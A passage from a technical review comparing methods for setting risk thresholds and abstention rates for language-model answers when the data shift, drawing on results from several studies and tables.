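The tests used five simulated streams and several real ones. For the real streams, the researchers recorded the outputs of small open models and grouped the prompts into blocks, so that the type of prompt changed abruptly. In one stream, Qwen2.5-1.5B answered 2,565 MMLU questions grouped by subject area. In another, GPT-2 continued 4,000 sentence openings grouped by toxicity, and a classifier rated the continuations for toxicity. The table shows how often the risk exceeded the limit in the 150 prompts after each change.

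| Limit | Simulated streams | Toxicity | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 80% | 14.4% | 9.7% |
| Adjusted, short window | 8.8% | 10.0% | 9.9% |
| PromptShift-CRC | 9.0% | 9.5% | 9.8% |

On the simulated streams the fixed limit was useless, and on the toxicity stream it was moderately too low. The toxicity result was the same with a second language model and a second classifier. On MMLU the fixed limit worked as well as the others. The median risk varied from 0.10 to 0.55 between subject areas, but the limit depends on the riskiest tenth of the outputs, and the risk at that point varied only from 0.955 to 0.980. A threshold can therefore still work after a large change in the data if the change does not affect the part of the distribution that the threshold depends on.

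The MMLU result has little practical value, however. With a limit near 1, the system met its target by withholding the model's answer on at least 99.9% of the questions.

PromptShift-CRC kept its failure rate down mostly by adjusting after each outcome. Without this adjustment, the failure rate after a change rose from 9% to 21% on the simulated streams. Even with it, the rate in the worst stretch of 120 prompts averaged about 19%. A long-run guarantee permits short runs of errors like these.

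The similarity weights in PromptShift-CRC added almost nothing. Opoku and Banahene compared the method with adjusted limits that were equally strict on average, and its failure rate after a change differed by at most 0.55 percentage points in any setting. Sharper weights and streams in which old types of prompt came back should both have favoured the method, but neither produced a consistent gain. Another method, which runs several step sizes at once and favours those that have done well, was as good or better in most settings. The only advantage Opoku and Banahene claim for PromptShift-CRC is that nobody has to choose a window. The shortest window was best on the simulated streams and the longest was best on the toxicity stream, and PromptShift-CRC always beat the worst window.

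They also tested whether unfamiliar prompts could serve as a warning when labels are missing. The 10% of prompts least like recent ones had a failure rate 4.4 percentage points lower than the rest on the toxicity stream, and 2.4 points higher on MMLU. An insurer that watched only for unusual questions could therefore miss when its threshold stopped working.

Calculating any of the adjusted limits requires the risk of every output, including those the system withholds. The researchers had recorded these risks in advance, but an insurer would have them only if staff checked every draft.

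### Entirely new datasets

In Kotte's most severe tests, the system applied a threshold from one dataset to another. Two of the transfers moved thresholds for finding names from news articles to social media posts and to Wikipedia, and a third moved thresholds from trivia questions to search-engine questions. Across 16 runs with different models, the models' base error rates on the new data ranged from 40% to 84%. The target selective error rate was 10%.

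Fixed thresholds missed the target in 14 of 16 runs, with error rates of 19% to 100% among the answers given. In the other 2, the system gave almost no answers. The thresholds probably had no guarantee even before the shift. In Kotte's main experiments, none of the three bounds certified a threshold at 10% for finding names or answering questions, even without a change of dataset.

The adjusted thresholds also missed the target in 14 of 16 runs. Kotte attributes this to the high base error rates and to the lack of feedback on withheld answers, but the wrong sign in the printed update rule explains the results better. Multiplying each run's selective error rate by its answer rate gives an overall error rate of 29% to 67% in 11 runs and less than 4% in the other 5, which are the two extremes that the printed rule leads to. A correctly signed update would have kept every run within about 8 percentage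 points of 10% on streams of this length, provided that the threshold could rise above every score.

These runs therefore don't test the method of Gibbs and Candès. A correct update would probably have missed the target too, because it keeps wrong answers near 10% of all questions, including unanswered ones. A system that answers half the questions would then get about 20% of its answers wrong.

Kotte's monitor, which receives the outcome of every draft, had no violations in the 16 runs because it answered essentially nothing. It never had enough evidence to certify a threshold, so it abstained more than the base error rates required (the abstention floor was between 33% and 83%).

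Kotte also reports four streams on which the monitor did answer. In three of them, the dataset did not change and the model's base error rate was already below the target, so a system with no threshold would also have passed. Only the fourth involved a real change of data, from news articles to social media posts, where the model's base error rate was 44%. The system answered 56% of the time and stayed within its target of 40%, an error rate few companies would accept.

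### How far a few new labels go

Salem and colleagues tested transfer from MMLU-Pro, a hard test with ten options per question, to ARC Challenge, which is easier for the model. They varied the number of labelled ARC questions available for calibration. The table shows Llama-3.1-8B's answer rate on ARC with a 10% error target.

| Source of calibration data | No ARC labels | 25 | 50 | 100 | 250 | 500 |
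|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro only | 29% | 29% | 29% | 29% | 29% | 29% |
| ARC only | 0% | 0% | 28% | 56% | 68% | 70% |
| Both, pooled | 29% | 33% | 34% | 36% | 39% | 42% |

Here the old threshold was too strict instead of too lenient. With Qwen3-4B and Gemma-3-4B, the system answered no ARC questions. A shift can thus make a system withhold most of its answers without causing any extra errors, and a company that monitors only errors would not notice.

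About 100 labels from the new dataset, ARC, were more useful than all of the old one, MMLU-Pro. With 25 labels, no threshold could pass, because the test requires at least 29 answers without an error. With 50 or fewer new labels, pooling the two datasets let the model answer more questions than using the new labels alone, although the researchers' summary suggests otherwise. But the pooled data resemble neither dataset, so the guarantee does not apply to ARC. Weighting the MMLU-Pro questions by their estimated resemblance to ARC raised the answer rate only to 38%.

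The researchers also tried to transfer thresholds from search-engine questions to TriviaQA, where the system answered nothing under any strategy. They conclude that thresholds do not transfer between such datasets. But the system also answered nothing with 500 labels from TriviaQA itself, so the models or their scores were probably not good enough for a 10% target there.

### Formal and informal certificates in simulation

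The procedure from *Certify or Refuse* has to guarantee both a minimum answer rate and a maximum selective error rate on the new data. Liu and colleagues tested it in 1,024 simulated settings, which combined four strengths of shift with 256 variations of the other conditions, and ran each setting at least 1,000 times. Because they had built the simulation, they knew whether each certificate was true.

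| Procedure | Settings in which it certified a threshold | False certificates |
|---|---|---|
| Formal, true weights known | 583 | 0 |
| Formal, weights estimated | 8 | 0 |
| No test of the answer rate | 112 | 107,157 |
| Weighted conformal prediction | 40 | 60,469 |
| Measured rates with no safety margin | 1,024 | 190,914 |

The comparison puts two of the informal methods at a disadvantage. It counts a certificate as false if the threshold misses either requirement, but neither weighted conformal prediction nor the procedure with no test of the answer rate is meant to guarantee both. The last row is a fairer test. Its method estimates both rates on weighted data and accepts any threshold that appears to meet the requirements, as many developers would. It gave a false certificate in about 18% of runs, more than three times the permitted 5%.

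The formal procedures' guarantees held in every run, but the version a company could use, which has to estimate the weights, rarely certified a threshold. It certified one in 8 settings, compared with 583 when the weights were known. So in at least 575 settings, a suitable threshold existed but the usable version did not certify it.

The two procedures differ largely in how much data they need. In one setting, the procedure with known weights certified every time with about 16,000 examples, while the one with estimated weights needed about a million. Part of this gap comes from other differences between the two versions. Certification also depends heavily on the number of groups. With about a million examples, the procedure with estimated weights, which is the usable one, certified in every run with 4 groups, in 72% of runs with 8, and in none with 16 or more. An insurer with 199 labelled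 questions has far less data than these tests used.

The simulated shifts also kept the weight constant within each group, as the procedure assumes. When Liu and colleagues broke this assumption in another simulation, the version with estimated weights issued false certificates, but the version with known weights stayed valid.

### From Wikipedia questions to news questions

Liu and colleagues also tried the procedure on real questions. The calibration data came from SQuAD, which has questions about Wikipedia passages, and the new data from NewsQA, which has questions about news articles. The system had to answer at least 60% of the news questions with at most 10% of its answers wrong and a failure probability of 5%. An answer counted as right if its words overlapped enough with a reference answer. The researchers fixed these requirements before looking at the data.

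The procedure did not certify a threshold in any of the 1,000 resamples with Llama-3-8B or the 1,000 with DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a stronger model. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the researchers also tried 11 variations of the number of groups, the limit on the weights and similar choices, and the procedure did not certify a threshold under any of them.

They then used the labels on 4,212 news questions to estimate the highest answer rate each model could reach with 10% of its answers wrong. That rate was 5% for Llama and 21% for DeepSeek, far below 60%. Even with a 20% error target, DeepSeek could reach only about 53%. Refusal was the right result, and more calibration data would not have changed it.

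The informal method with no safety margin accepted a threshold in 99.9% of resamples with Llama, and 28% of the answers were wrong. With DeepSeek, it accepted a threshold in only one of 1,000 resamples, where 22% of the answers were wrong. DeepSeek, the stronger model, made false certificates rarer here, but the method was no sounder.

This test shows that the formal procedure can correctly certify no threshold. But it also certified none in most of the simulated settings where a suitable threshold existed, so that result is weak evidence about whether the model is good enough. There is still no example on real data in which the usable version certified a threshold that then proved safe.

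The evidence is also limited by the models tested. Apart from DeepSeek, the language models in these four studies have at most 72 billion parameters, and most have 8 billion or fewer. The best current models should qualify for a given target more often, but an old threshold could still fail because a new prompt or policy can change what a score means.

### Ranked lists and systems in use

None of these four studies tested a ranked list, and earlier experiments on lists did not test the guarantees under shift. For instance, Angelopoulos, Krauth and colleagues split their search queries at random, and De Toni and colleagues did the same with first viewings on Kuaishou, so the calibration and test data were alike by design.

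The results for single answers apply only partly to ranked lists. A help-page search would face the same danger from a harder mix of queries, and a separate threshold for each query type should help for the same reason. The lack of feedback about missing pages is a bigger obstacle. The insurer can learn from complaints that a page it showed was useless, and could tighten a limit on bad results after each complaint. It gets no such signal about a relevant page that never appeared, so it cannot adjust a limit on missing pages this way unless staff search the whole site for a sample of queries.

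The four studies also report no trials in a system that people were using. They used simulated data or stored benchmarks, where the right answer to every question was available as soon as it was needed. If the insurer's staff took a week to check replies, a threshold that updates after every outcome would lag by a week, and a storm would be over before the threshold first adjusted to it.
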